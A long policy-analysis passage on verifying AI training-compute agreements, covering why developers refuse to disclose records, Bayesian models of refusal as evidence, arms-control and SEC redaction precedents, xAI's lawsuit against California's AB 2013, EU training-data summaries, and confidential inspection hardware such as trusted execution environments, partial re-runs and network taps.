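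The full training dataset would be awkward to steal during a visit. At four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up about 80 terabytes, compared with one terabyte for 500 billion weights at two bytes each. The most valuable part could be far smaller, such as a set of expert solutions to difficult problems. An inspector checking a cap might need only the number of tokens, but confirming that number could require access to the data.

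User data also raise privacy problems. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of shared chatbot conversations became publicly searchable, and that data brokers sold transcripts containing patient information that healthcare workers had typed in. It adds that verification could expose sensitive data. A developer that trains on conversations might refuse to disclose them in order to protect its users or comply with privacy law.

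### Legal exposure and other reasons to refuse

A developer may also refuse because its records would help someone sue it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Another developer with similar files could have followed every rule about training computation and still want to hide its list of training data.

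A developer that hasn't committed the violation being checked may still refuse to disclose data because it wants to conceal infringement. The law doesn't protect that motive, but the motive still makes a refusal weaker evidence of the violation. Whether the motive is legitimate matters when deciding whether to excuse the refusal or compensate the developer.

A modest legal risk can change whether compliant developers disclose. In the earlier example, with ten violators, ninety compliant developers and a sanction of 100, every compliant developer ends up disclosing if secrecy costs are spread evenly from 0 to 30. A legal exposure of 10 for each developer raises that range to 10 to 40. If everyone refuses, suspicion stays at 10% and the expected sanction for refusing is 10, which is no more than any compliant developer would lose by disclosing. General refusal can then last, although general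 disclosure remains possible.

An agreement could remove much of the legal risk of disclosure by barring the use of verification data in other legal cases. Copyright holders would probably object, since inspectors might be the only outsiders who ever saw the evidence of infringement. Without such a bar, the list of training data could be the hardest record to obtain from some developers, even if it contained few useful trade secrets.

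Developers may also withhold data for reasons other than keeping their methods from rivals. Chip records might reveal that a developer bought smuggled hardware, and logs might reveal that a widely advertised model came from a small training run and several failures. Violators refuse to disclose anyway, so fear of such exposure mainly affects how many compliant developers refuse.

### The firm's loss and the state's

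International agreements bind governments, which can order companies to open their records or compensate them for the losses. Disclosure costs a country less than it costs the company when some of the company's lost profits go to domestic competitors. Suppose a company would lose $2 billion in profits, $1.5 billion of which would go to competitors in the same country. The country would lose only $500 million. If refusing to disclose would cost the government $3 billion, it could pay the company the full $2 billion and still lose less than it would by refusing.

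The country's loss is closer to the company's if disclosure benefits foreign rather than domestic competitors, which is more likely when inspectors report to a rival state. Compensation also gives the company a reason to exaggerate its loss, and some companies may be powerful enough to resist an order to disclose. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects AI companies to gain political influence and use it to lobby against restraint.

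Governments also have secrets, including which data centers do military work. Daley points out that laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers and intelligence agencies would all have to carry out an agreement, and that each has different secrets and incentives. An intelligence agency that shares a data center with a laboratory might block an inspection that the laboratory would accept.

State secrets also tend to last longer. The location of a large data center, for example, stays sensitive because a government can't keep moving it. Jane Vaynman explains in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that some information can't be given to inspectors without exposing secrets. If inspectors need to know where military bases are, an adversary could use the same list to choose targets. Governments also have good reason to expect inspectors to spy, since American and Soviet inspection teams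 routinely included intelligence staff.

A national regulator may already know most of these secrets, so the state loses little by showing it the records. The state loses more if it shows them to inspectors from a rival state, or publishes them, which would let the rival read them too. The loss from showing them to an international inspectorate falls in between, depending on who staffs it and how well it keeps secrets.

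### Coe and Vaynman's model

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models the trade-off between proving compliance and staying secure. In the model, one state can secretly try to arm, and it chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. The other can offer concessions in return for restraint, or respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. Both would prefer a deal to conflict, as long as neither gains by breaking the deal.

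For a deal to hold, the chance of being caught has to outweigh the temptation to cheat. Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ the probability that the attempt succeeds. The attempt costs k, and success is worth A to the state that arms. G is the most the other state can offer as a reward for keeping the deal. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition is:

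(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × G ≥ λA − k

The left side is the reward a cheater expects to lose, either because monitoring catches it before it succeeds or because it succeeds in arming and everyone then knows. The right side is what it expects to gain by trying to arm.

Suppose G is 50, A is 200 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is 19 and monitoring has to detect at least 31% of attempts. If the chance of success is 20%, monitoring has to detect about 73%. Satellites and spies may be able to detect enough attempts without the other state's help. If they can't, the deal needs inspections or some other form of cooperation.

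A deal also requires that inspections not reveal too much. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a conflict, and beyond some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. If it reaches that point when inspections can detect 50% of attempts to cheat, a deal is possible if a 31% detection rate is enough to deter cheating, but not if deterrence requires 73%. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

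In the two-type model of AI inspections, each developer's secrecy cost is fixed. Here the cost comes from what the inspecting state might do with the information. A believable promise not to misuse the information would reduce the cost, but rivals find it hard to make one.

The model also suggests that states with the most to hide won't sign a voluntary agreement. A refusal to allow inspections would then come from a state that had once considered them acceptable, so the refusal should be stronger evidence of a violation. It would be weaker evidence if the state's secrets had become more valuable since it signed.

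### Iraq, the interwar treaties and the Cold War

Iraq never had that choice, because the UN Security Council imposed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive visits. Almost all of this obstruction was at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programs and protected Saddam. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might also be protecting the regime.

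Iraq is probably the clearest historical example of a verifier misreading an innocent refusal. Officials already had strong reason to suspect that Iraq had weapons, because it had hidden weapons programs before. But its refusals were weaker evidence than they thought, since Iraq would have protected Saddam's security with or without weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction, and building one took years. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. An AI developer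 or a government could similarly refuse inspections to hide how far behind it was.

During the Cold War, the first agreement limiting American and Soviet long-range missiles relied on satellites to count them. Shorter-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to track. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections, including the use of a sensor at a production plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

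The cases fit the theory, but three chosen examples can't show how often secrecy prevents an agreement. Coe and Vaynman say that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which shows that the races were important but doesn't show that fear of inspections caused them all. Other things also changed at the same time. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they decided their military was hiding waste and incompetence, so some of the earlier security objections may have been exaggerated. The usual explanation for Iraq's behavior is that it wanted Iran to think it had weapons, but Coe and Vaynman rely on later research that found no evidence for this.

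The model also concerns military secrets, assumes no false alarms, and includes no companies with commercial secrets of their own. It is therefore more useful for understanding why a state would turn away foreign inspectors than why a laboratory would withhold its logs from a domestic regulator.

### Whether AI makes the problem worse

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and often share the same systems, so inspectors can't check one without exposing the other. Nuclear power is different, they say, because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's conventional forces. They expect that verifying limits on AI models would require disclosing algorithms, training data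 and plans for using the models.

Daley thinks large computing clusters are easier to monitor because they are visible, but the same cluster may train a commercial model one week and do intelligence work the next. He also fears a feedback loop in which better analysis makes each piece of data more revealing, so states share less and their rivals, still uncertain, demand more.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, concluding that serious effort could make it possible within a few years to verify compliance with rules for AI in data centers, using specialized hardware and a jointly checked facility for confidential computation. It expects verification to be much harder politically for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. *The Closing Window* cites the START nuclear treaties as a partial precedent for intrusive inspections between major powers, but warns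 that such powers may refuse checks at sensitive sites.

These authors disagree less than they seem to, because they have different rules in mind. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is strongest for limits on what a model can do or how a military uses it. To verify a cap on training computation, inspectors might need only chip counts and running times, at least until something looks wrong. The dispute over a cap is mainly about whether inspectors could trust those totals without examining the work itself. If they couldn't, verifying a cap would expose much the same secrets as verifying a broader rule.

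AI's technical secrets go out of date quickly, which is an advantage over older weapons. A training method might be worth little after two years, while the location of a missile base could matter for decades. This helps companies more than states, whose secrets are often about places and capacity.

### Which demands probably cost the most

No published study has compared these losses with a sanction for breaking an AI agreement, so the ratings below are judgments. They assume a sanction that would hurt a leading developer but not shut it down or, in the last row, serious trade restrictions on a state.

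| Demand | Who sees the data | Probable secrecy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours, tokens and dates for one run | National regulator | Far below the sanction |
| Basic facts about the architecture | National regulator or international inspectorate | Far below the sanction |
| Weights the developer has already published | Anyone | None |
| Supervised tests of an unreleased model | International inspectorate | Well below the sanction if leaks are unlikely |
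| List of training data | Anyone who could sue, or pass it to someone who could | From very low to above the sanction, depending on what the developer used |
| Copy of an unreleased model's weights | International inspectorate | Near the sanction, or above it if leaks are likely |
| Full training code and experiment logs | International inspectorate or rival state | Near or above the sanction |
| Access to a data center that also does military work | Rival state | Near or above the sanction |

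The rating for copied weights is the least certain. Weights lose their value quickly, but a single leak is irreversible, and there is no record of how well an international AI inspectorate keeps secrets. The ratings for code and experiment logs are somewhat more certain, because even an honest inspector would leave knowing what was in the code and logs.

If a violation is thought very unlikely to begin with, everyone can still refuse to disclose, even when they would lose far less by disclosing than from the sanction. But a developer has few innocent reasons to refuse to tell its own regulator the total chip-hours for one run, so that refusal should count against it much more heavily than a refusal to show its training code to inspectors from a rival state.

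## Checking whether a claimed secrecy cost is real

If valuable secrets excuse a refusal, every developer that refuses has a reason to claim that its secrets are valuable. In the earlier case, ten violators and forty-five of the ninety compliant developers refuse. Suppose all fifty-five send a letter claiming that disclosure would cost them twice the sanction. The letters leave suspicion at 18%, because violators wrote ten of the fifty-five letters.

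Game theorists call a developer's claim that its secrecy costs are high "cheap talk", because making the claim doesn't directly reduce the developer's payoff and the verifier can't check it. Cheap talk can carry information when the speaker and the listener want similar things. But every developer that refuses wants the verifier to think its secrecy costs are high, so they all make the same claim whether or not it is true.

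Believing the letters would also change who refuses. If a letter brought suspicion back to the prior of 10%, a developer that refused would face an expected sanction of 10 instead of 18 when the full sanction is 100. Compliant developers with secrets worth between 10 and 18 would stop disclosing, and violators would lose less.

Proof of a high secrecy cost would be better evidence than a letter, but it wouldn't show that a developer is compliant, because a violator's secrets can be just as valuable. The proof only shows that a compliant developer in the same position might also have refused, which makes the refusal weaker evidence of a violation. Every violator in the model refuses, so a refusal can never lower the probability of a violation below the prior, however good the excuse.

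### Sorting developers by likely cost

A verifier can learn more from refusals if it can observe something that tends to accompany high secrecy costs. Suppose there are two groups of 100 developers, each with ten violators. In the first group, developers use methods that nobody else has, and 60% of the compliant ones refuse. In the second, developers have already published most of their methods, and 5% of the compliant ones refuse.

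| Group | Violators refusing | Compliant developers refusing | Suspicion after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost | 10 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 16% |
| Low-cost | 10 of 10 | 4 or 5 of 90 | 69% |
| Both together | 20 of 20 | 58 or 59 of 180 | 25% |

The verifier still doesn't know which developers are telling the truth about their secrets, but it can start with the low-cost developers that refused. It would find ten violators among those 14 or 15, and would have to investigate 64 high-cost developers to find the other ten.

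Sorting also affects how many developers refuse. Suppose secrecy costs are spread evenly from 0 to 30 in one half of the industry and from 0 to 200 in the other, the prior probability of a violation is 10%, and the sanction is 100. If the verifier can't tell the halves apart, suspicion settles at about 13%, and 57% of compliant developers in the low-cost half refuse. If it can, every compliant developer in the low-cost half discloses, so a refusal there proves a violation. In the other half, 95% of compliant developers still refuse, and suspicion is barely above the prior. Sorting therefore lets the verifier identify half of the violators without lowering anyone's secrecy costs.

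The most convincing evidence of a high cost is probably what a developer gave up to protect its secrets before anyone demanded them. He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Proprietary Information Cost of Contracting with the Government*, studied American companies that bid for federal contracts. Contractors have to give the government proprietary information, which outsiders may obtain through freedom-of-information requests. Companies became more willing to bid after a Supreme Court ruling better protected this information, which suggests that some had previously passed up business to keep their secrets. An AI developer could point to a similar sacrifice if it had turned down a profitable contract because the customer wanted to see its training code.

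Confidentiality agreements and locked servers are weaker evidence that a secrecy cost is real, since nearly every developer has them. Checking whether a developer has already shown the same records to a cloud provider, an investor or an outside auditor would be more useful, though each may have seen only a small part of them.

The verifier has to sort developers by something violators can't easily imitate. If developers that publish nothing get gentler treatment, violators will stop publishing. In the example with two groups of 100, if all ten low-cost violators passed as high-cost developers, suspicion in the high-cost group would rise from 16% to 27%, and every low-cost developer still refusing would be innocent.

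Spot checks could deter false claims of high secrecy costs, but only with large penalties. With a sanction of 100, a violator that passes as a high-cost developer cuts its expected loss from 69 to 16. If the verifier detects one false claim in four and moves the developer back to the low-cost group, lying still cuts the expected loss by about 40. The penalty for a detected false claim would have to exceed about 160 to deter lying.

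### When the best excuse goes with the highest prior

So far, the two groups have had the same share of violators, which may be unrealistic for a cap on training runs. The developers closest to the cap are likely to have some of the most valuable methods, and they have the most to gain from exceeding it.

Suppose that 20% of these developers are violators and that 60% of the compliant ones refuse:

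μ = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.29

With a prior of 10%, the same refusal rate gave a posterior of 16%. The excuse is as good as before, but the verifier was more suspicious to begin with.

Suppose that in a group of small developers, 2% are violators and 5% of the compliant ones refuse. Suspicion after a refusal is again 29%, so on these figures a verifier has equal reason to investigate a refusal from a small developer or a large one. If it considered only how often compliant developers refuse, it would focus on the small developers, and if it considered only how common violators are, it would focus on the large ones.

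A developer can look more suspicious after proving that its secrets are valuable. Suppose 80% of violators can prove this but only 40% of compliant developers can, because the best new methods tend to come from the largest runs. If the prior probability of a violation is 10%, the proof alone raises it to 18%. If all violators with such proof refuse verification and 60% of compliant developers with such proof also refuse, a refusal raises the probability to 27%.

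The correlation could also run the other way. A developer with unusually efficient methods gets more out of each operation, so it has less need to break a cap on computation. The violator might instead be a developer trying to make up for poor methods with a larger run. If only 5% of the high-cost group were violators, the probability of a violation after a refusal would be about 8%. No inspection record exists yet to show which pattern is more common, so a verifier would have to estimate each group's prior from other evidence, such as chip purchases and power use.

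The model by Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, in which disclosure costs rise with private information, deals with a related problem. A manager knows the firm's value with probability q, and disclosing it costs c. Both rise with some trait that outsiders can see, such as the size of an investment project. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of firms that disclose works out as:

1 − cq − √(1 − q + c²q²)

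In one of their examples, the trait x runs from 0 to 1, q equals x and c equals half of x. The formula implies that about 9% of firms disclose when x is 0.2, 16% when it is 0.6, 13% when it is 0.8 and none when it is 1. Most silent firms at the low end have nothing to disclose, while those at the high end all know their value but would lose too much by revealing it.

They found the same rise and fall in real companies. When they sorted firms into fifths by capital spending, voluntary disclosure increased over the first two fifths, leveled off in the third and dropped sharply in the top fifth. Firms that depended on a few large customers showed a similar pattern. In both cases the changes were well over 50%. Earlier researchers had looked for a straight line, which may be why they got conflicting results.

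Refusals by AI developers might follow the opposite curve, with many among small teams that kept poor records, fewer among mid-sized developers and many again among the leaders. If a verifier saw more refusals near the cap, it couldn't conclude from that alone that the leaders were cheating. But the model links costs to how much firms know and doesn't make bad news more common where costs are high, so it can't show whether AI developers with valuable secrets are also more likely to be violators.

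### What companies hide in redacted contracts

Researchers can test secrecy claims more directly by studying contracts. American companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they may black out details that would help competitors and don't matter to investors. A company with bad news has an incentive to claim that the details meet both conditions when they don't.

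Early research mostly took the claims at face value. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, presumed that information was proprietary if the SEC allowed its redaction. They were studying the effect on investors, and expected redactions to make them warier of trading with someone who knew more.

Later researchers asked what the companies were hiding. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su describe a test based on short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall and who often have much the same information as managers. They measured how heavily short sellers were betting against each company and removed the part that other factors could explain. The remainder predicted falling share prices, so it seemed to be a reasonable sign of hidden bad news.

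Companies with more of this unexplained short selling asked to redact more in the following quarter, even after the researchers allowed for competition in products and technology. Redactions tended to precede poor results when this short selling was high and good results when it was low. So some companies were apparently hiding bad news and others were protecting secrets, though all gave the same kind of reason.

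The link was stronger where companies faced less risk of lawsuits, where chief executives' pay depended more on the share price, and where large investors monitored companies less closely. Managers in these conditions gain most from hiding bad news or risk least by doing so, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

Individual cases are harder to interpret. Bao and colleagues mention that Tesla made almost 3,000 redactions in two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. Tesla was also starting production of a new car, which involves signing many supplier contracts that a company wouldn't want competitors to read. The redactions may have been meant to hide the losses or to protect those contracts.

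The timing of a refusal can also help test whether a secrecy cost is real. Yoo (2019), in *Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?*, found that companies redact more when wage talks with a union are about to start. The old union contract's expiry date determines when the talks happen, and competitors have no special reason to want the company's secrets then, so the extra redactions probably had more to do with the union than with competitors. An inspector could check whether a developer's refusal followed a change in its chip use. A developer that opened its records for years and then refused just after its chip use jumped would need a better explanation than one that had refused from the start, though the jump might also mean that it had found something worth protecting.

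Until 2019, the SEC required companies to justify every redaction in a formal application and include an unredacted copy, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper. Companies can now redact without asking first. SEC staff may still request the full contract afterwards, according to the law firm Skadden (2024).

Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) report in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* that companies redacted more often after the change. They also found that insider trading increases after companies file redacted contracts, and that the increase was larger once the SEC reviewed less. Insiders can profit only from information that matters to the share price, so at least some of the redactions broke the rule against redacting information that matters to investors. The rise in redactions is weaker evidence of abuse, because an easier procedure also encourages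 companies with genuine secrets to redact more.

Other evidence can therefore help separate the two motives, at least on average. An AI verifier would see too few refusals to run tests like these, but it could follow the SEC's earlier practice and require developers to justify each item they withhold. A developer that objects to showing its code would then need a separate reason for withholding its chip-hours.

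### xAI's challenge to a training-data law

The best-documented dispute over an AI developer's secrecy claim so far comes from California. AB 2013, a state law that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length from a federal court's order, which lists twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the datasets' sources or owners, roughly how much data they contain, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it.

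xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state on 29 December 2025. It posted a limited summary the next day and in January asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. It argued that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak and was too vague to follow.

The property argument depends on a claim about secrecy costs. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods for cleaning them. It argues that competitors who learned the sources would immediately acquire any data they lacked, that the sizes would help them find gaps in their own data, and that the cleaning methods would show them which data xAI considers most useful.

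To show that it had kept this information secret, xAI described its confidentiality agreements, security alerts and simulated break-ins. It also limits employees to the datasets they need and ends their access when a project finishes. But it explained why sources matter using a hypothetical developer that trains on legal documents from less obvious websites, and didn't reveal which unusual sources it used itself.

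Judge Jesus Bernal rejected xAI's request on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found the company's account too general, according to PPC Land (2026). xAI hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It also acknowledged in its complaint that many developers' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

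American trade-secret law already requires more than this. A company must identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from what people in the field generally know. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains this rule using a 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Whether a company has met the requirement is a question of fact, so xAI can still try to prove its claim with better evidence later in the case.

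The same rule would work for a verifier. Almost any AI developer could have made xAI's general argument, even one with ordinary data and methods, so the argument couldn't show that xAI belonged in a high-cost group. Specific details might have shown this, and a court can examine them in private if the company fears that giving them will reveal the secret. xAI itself pointed out that courts have issued orders protecting AI training data from disclosure during lawsuits.

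xAI did no better on its other arguments. The judge thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it gives customers information about a product they may use. Courts allow more regulation of commercial speech than of political speech. He saw a real possibility that xAI would eventually win on this point, but not the likelihood it needed to suspend the law. He also thought the list of topics was probably clear enough, and observed that xAI had no trouble using the word "dataset" in its own complaint.

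The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed. In May it told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California replied in July that the law covers only facts that help consumers choose a model (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supported the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be lenient with laws that help accurate product information circulate.

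The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten other AI disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers could then refuse some demands on constitutional grounds even if disclosure would not harm them. The effect on inspections might be smaller. PPC Land reports that Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to inform the public directly and distinguished this from a duty to report to the government.

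### What rivals' disclosures show

Loring (2026), a lawyer at the firm Jones Walker, and *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) both point out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries under the California law. Their compliance does not by itself show that xAI's secrecy costs would be low.

This reasoning is sound in some circumstances. Suppose a verifier doesn't know whether revealing a type of record would be damaging or mostly harmless, and considers both equally likely. If it would be damaging, 60% of compliant developers would refuse; if mostly harmless, 5% would. A refusal then raises suspicion from 10% to 25%. Now suppose two rivals disclose first. The chance that two compliant developers would both disclose is 16% if disclosure is damaging and 90% if it is mostly harmless, so it is probably mostly harmless. If a third developer then refuses,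 suspicion rises to 46%.

The calculation assumes that all three developers received the same demand and have similar secrets. Both assumptions may be wrong in the xAI case. A company that relies on unusual data has more to lose by naming its sources than one that trains on mostly the same websites as its competitors. xAI said that its success came partly from data its competitors lacked. If xAI could prove this, the competitors' disclosures would be weak evidence of how much disclosure would harm xAI.

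The companies may also have disclosed different amounts, since the California statute doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, as the research institute LawAI notes. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently considered the summaries they wrote worth posting, but we can't infer from this what either would lose by revealing more. xAI didn't refuse outright, since it posted a summary too. The dispute is about whether the state can demand more detail.

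California's demand is also much narrower than an inspector's would be. Tyler Whitmer and Ben Rashkovich, who oppose xAI's suit, compare the summary to a list of ingredients. They emphasize in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that developers don't have to reveal weights or source code. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model on one of her drawings. She might learn from a summary which dataset to check and when the company collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

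In another respect, though, the California law is more demanding, because competitors can read whatever a developer posts. An inspector would see more sensitive records but would have a duty to keep them confidential. A developer could reasonably refuse to publish its data sources but agree to show them to an inspector, and another could post a bland summary but refuse to open its logs. xAI's lawsuit and its rivals' summaries are therefore poor evidence of how each company would respond to a confidential inspection.

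The timing of AB 2013 may strengthen xAI's claim. LawAI explains that whether the government has taken a trade secret depends partly on whether its owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. The state passed AB 2013 in 2024, but the law covers models released since 2022. Developers would have less ground for this complaint if they knew, before starting a training run, which records inspectors would see under an agreement.

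### Training-data summaries in the EU

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the template the European Commission published in July 2025, providers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied most of their scraped text. For a large company, this means the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. The template requires much less detail about data licensed privately from publishers, partly to protect trade secrets.

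The EU sets the required level of detail itself, whereas California left it open. This makes refusals easier to compare, because every provider of a new model faces the same demand. The summaries also help check claims made elsewhere. A developer that has listed its main web sources in Europe can hardly argue in California that naming them would destroy a trade secret, though it might still have a good argument about its licensed data or cleaning methods.

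The AI Office's August letters to more than 30 companies showed that compliance was incomplete. How many have published since then is unclear.

Some companies that haven't published a summary may have nothing to hide. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish one for any model they put on the market before 2 August 2025. A company that offers only older models therefore isn't breaking the rule yet, but one that released a model this year without a summary is. Release dates show which companies have the extra time, regardless of what they claim about their secrets.

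## Lowering the cost of disclosure with confidential inspection

A developer can't cite its trade secrets as a reason to refuse an inspection that wouldn't expose them. An inspector checking a cap on training runs only has to find out whether a run stayed under it. Confidential inspection is meant to establish this without letting anyone outside the company read the weights, code or logs.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the developer train its model as it declared? Do the model, code and data meet the rules? Did the data centers inspectors know about do any undeclared work? Are there data centers inspectors don't know about?

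One of their six layers of verification relies on security features built into AI chips. Two rely on devices attached to the chips: network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. A complete version of any one layer could answer all four questions, so an agreement that used several could still work if one failed.

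### Testing a model inside a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting anyone, including the machine's owner, see the data inside. Some NVIDIA AI chips offer this under the name Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to run tests that both sides have approved, while the developer keeps its model secret.

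The procedure also needs a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can recover the weights from the hash.

In one possible version, the developer hashes each checkpoint during training and immediately gives the hash to the verifier. Later, both sides read and approve the code of a test program. The developer loads its encrypted weights into the processor but keeps the key until the processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running. This assures the developer that nobody has swapped the test for a program that copies files. The program then decrypts the weights, hashes them and compares the result with the verifier's hash. If the two match, it runs the test and releases the test result.

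The verifier learns the result, such as the number of weights or a perplexity score, and knows that the developer didn't substitute a harmless model. The verifier doesn't learn how much computation went into the model, because a hash only identifies a file.

Very little data can leak through the result of an inspection. A one-page report takes up about 3,000 bytes, while 500 billion weights take up a terabyte, over 300 million times as much. But one page might be enough to describe a valuable training method, so limiting the output protects weights better than methods. The verifier could also learn more than intended by asking many questions. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to narrow the number of weights to one of about a thousand ranges, so an agreement should limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

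A more serious leak could occur if someone broke into the processor. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this method soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. Baker and colleagues add that a party may not trust the chip's supplier. A Chinese laboratory, for instance, could have an honest reason not to load its best model onto an American-designed chip. Engineers still need a reliable way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and data centers might have to replace their less secure chips.

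### Repeating part of a training run

A verifier can find out how much computation produced a model by repeating a sample of the training. The developer first hands over hashes of its checkpoints, code and data, which commit it to a single account of the run. The verifier then picks a stretch between two checkpoints, and the developer sends the files for that stretch to a small cluster of chips that both sides guard. The cluster repeats the declared training from the earlier checkpoint, compares the result with the later checkpoint, and releases only the outcome of the comparison.

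Suppose a run took 42 million chip-hours and its checkpoints divide it into a thousand equal stretches. Repeating thirty of them would take about 1.25 million chip-hours, or 52 days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. If the developer had misstated a tenth of the stretches, a random sample of thirty would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. A developer that put all its undeclared training into one stretch would usually escape a random sample, so the verifier should also repeat any stretch in which the weights changed by an unusually large amount.

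If the results match, the verifier learns that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, which supports the declared number of tokens. The verifier doesn't have to see the code or the data.

The cluster holds weights, code and data in one place, so a single leak could expose all three. If such a leak would do the developer 400 units of harm, on a scale where the sanction is 100, even a 2% chance of it gives a secrecy cost of 8.

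Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues say that someone still has to build such clusters, and that researchers need better ways to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. Exact repetition is also difficult because chips round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which they add numbers. Two honest runs can therefore differ slightly, so a verifier has to tolerate enough difference to avoid accusing compliant developers, but not so much that violators have room to cheat.

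### Recording what the chips do

Tests and re-runs cover only the work a developer declares. To check that the developer didn't also train something in secret, a verifier needs an independent record of what the data center's chips were doing.

A network tap could make confidential inspection possible, because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. The tap copies this traffic, and a secure computer checks whether it fits the declared work. The verifier learns only whether there is a discrepancy. But the traffic can contain much of the model, and someone could use a hidden flaw in the tap to steal it, so both sides would have to examine the device before anyone installed it.

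A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips that chip communicates with. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years from the start of work, and then fit it to existing chips. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

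Power sensors reveal less because they show how hard the chips worked but not what they worked on, although a continuous record could still reveal outages or busy periods. However, their readings may be too imprecise to rule out an illegal run. A data center with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 8% of the total. If power readings left a tenth of the year's activity unexplained, an illegal run of that size could go undetected.

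Scher and Thiergart think a verifier would have difficulty identifying a type of work from its power use if a government were trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could record the power use of known tasks. But this would again give a developer that wants to protect its code a reason to refuse.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because even a million tokens a second is only about four megabytes a second. In a large distributed training run, each group would have to send out its proposed changes to the weights at every step. For a model with 500 billion weights, that could be a terabyte, which would take nearly three days to send at the same speed, and training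 takes many thousands of steps. Compression would shorten the transfers, so these figures only show why the method could work.

Inspectors would need to enter the building to check the connections but wouldn't need to see any code. A developer that uses a data center only to run finished models would therefore have few innocent reasons to refuse. The method isn't suitable for a data center where the agreement allows large training runs, because those need the fast connections.

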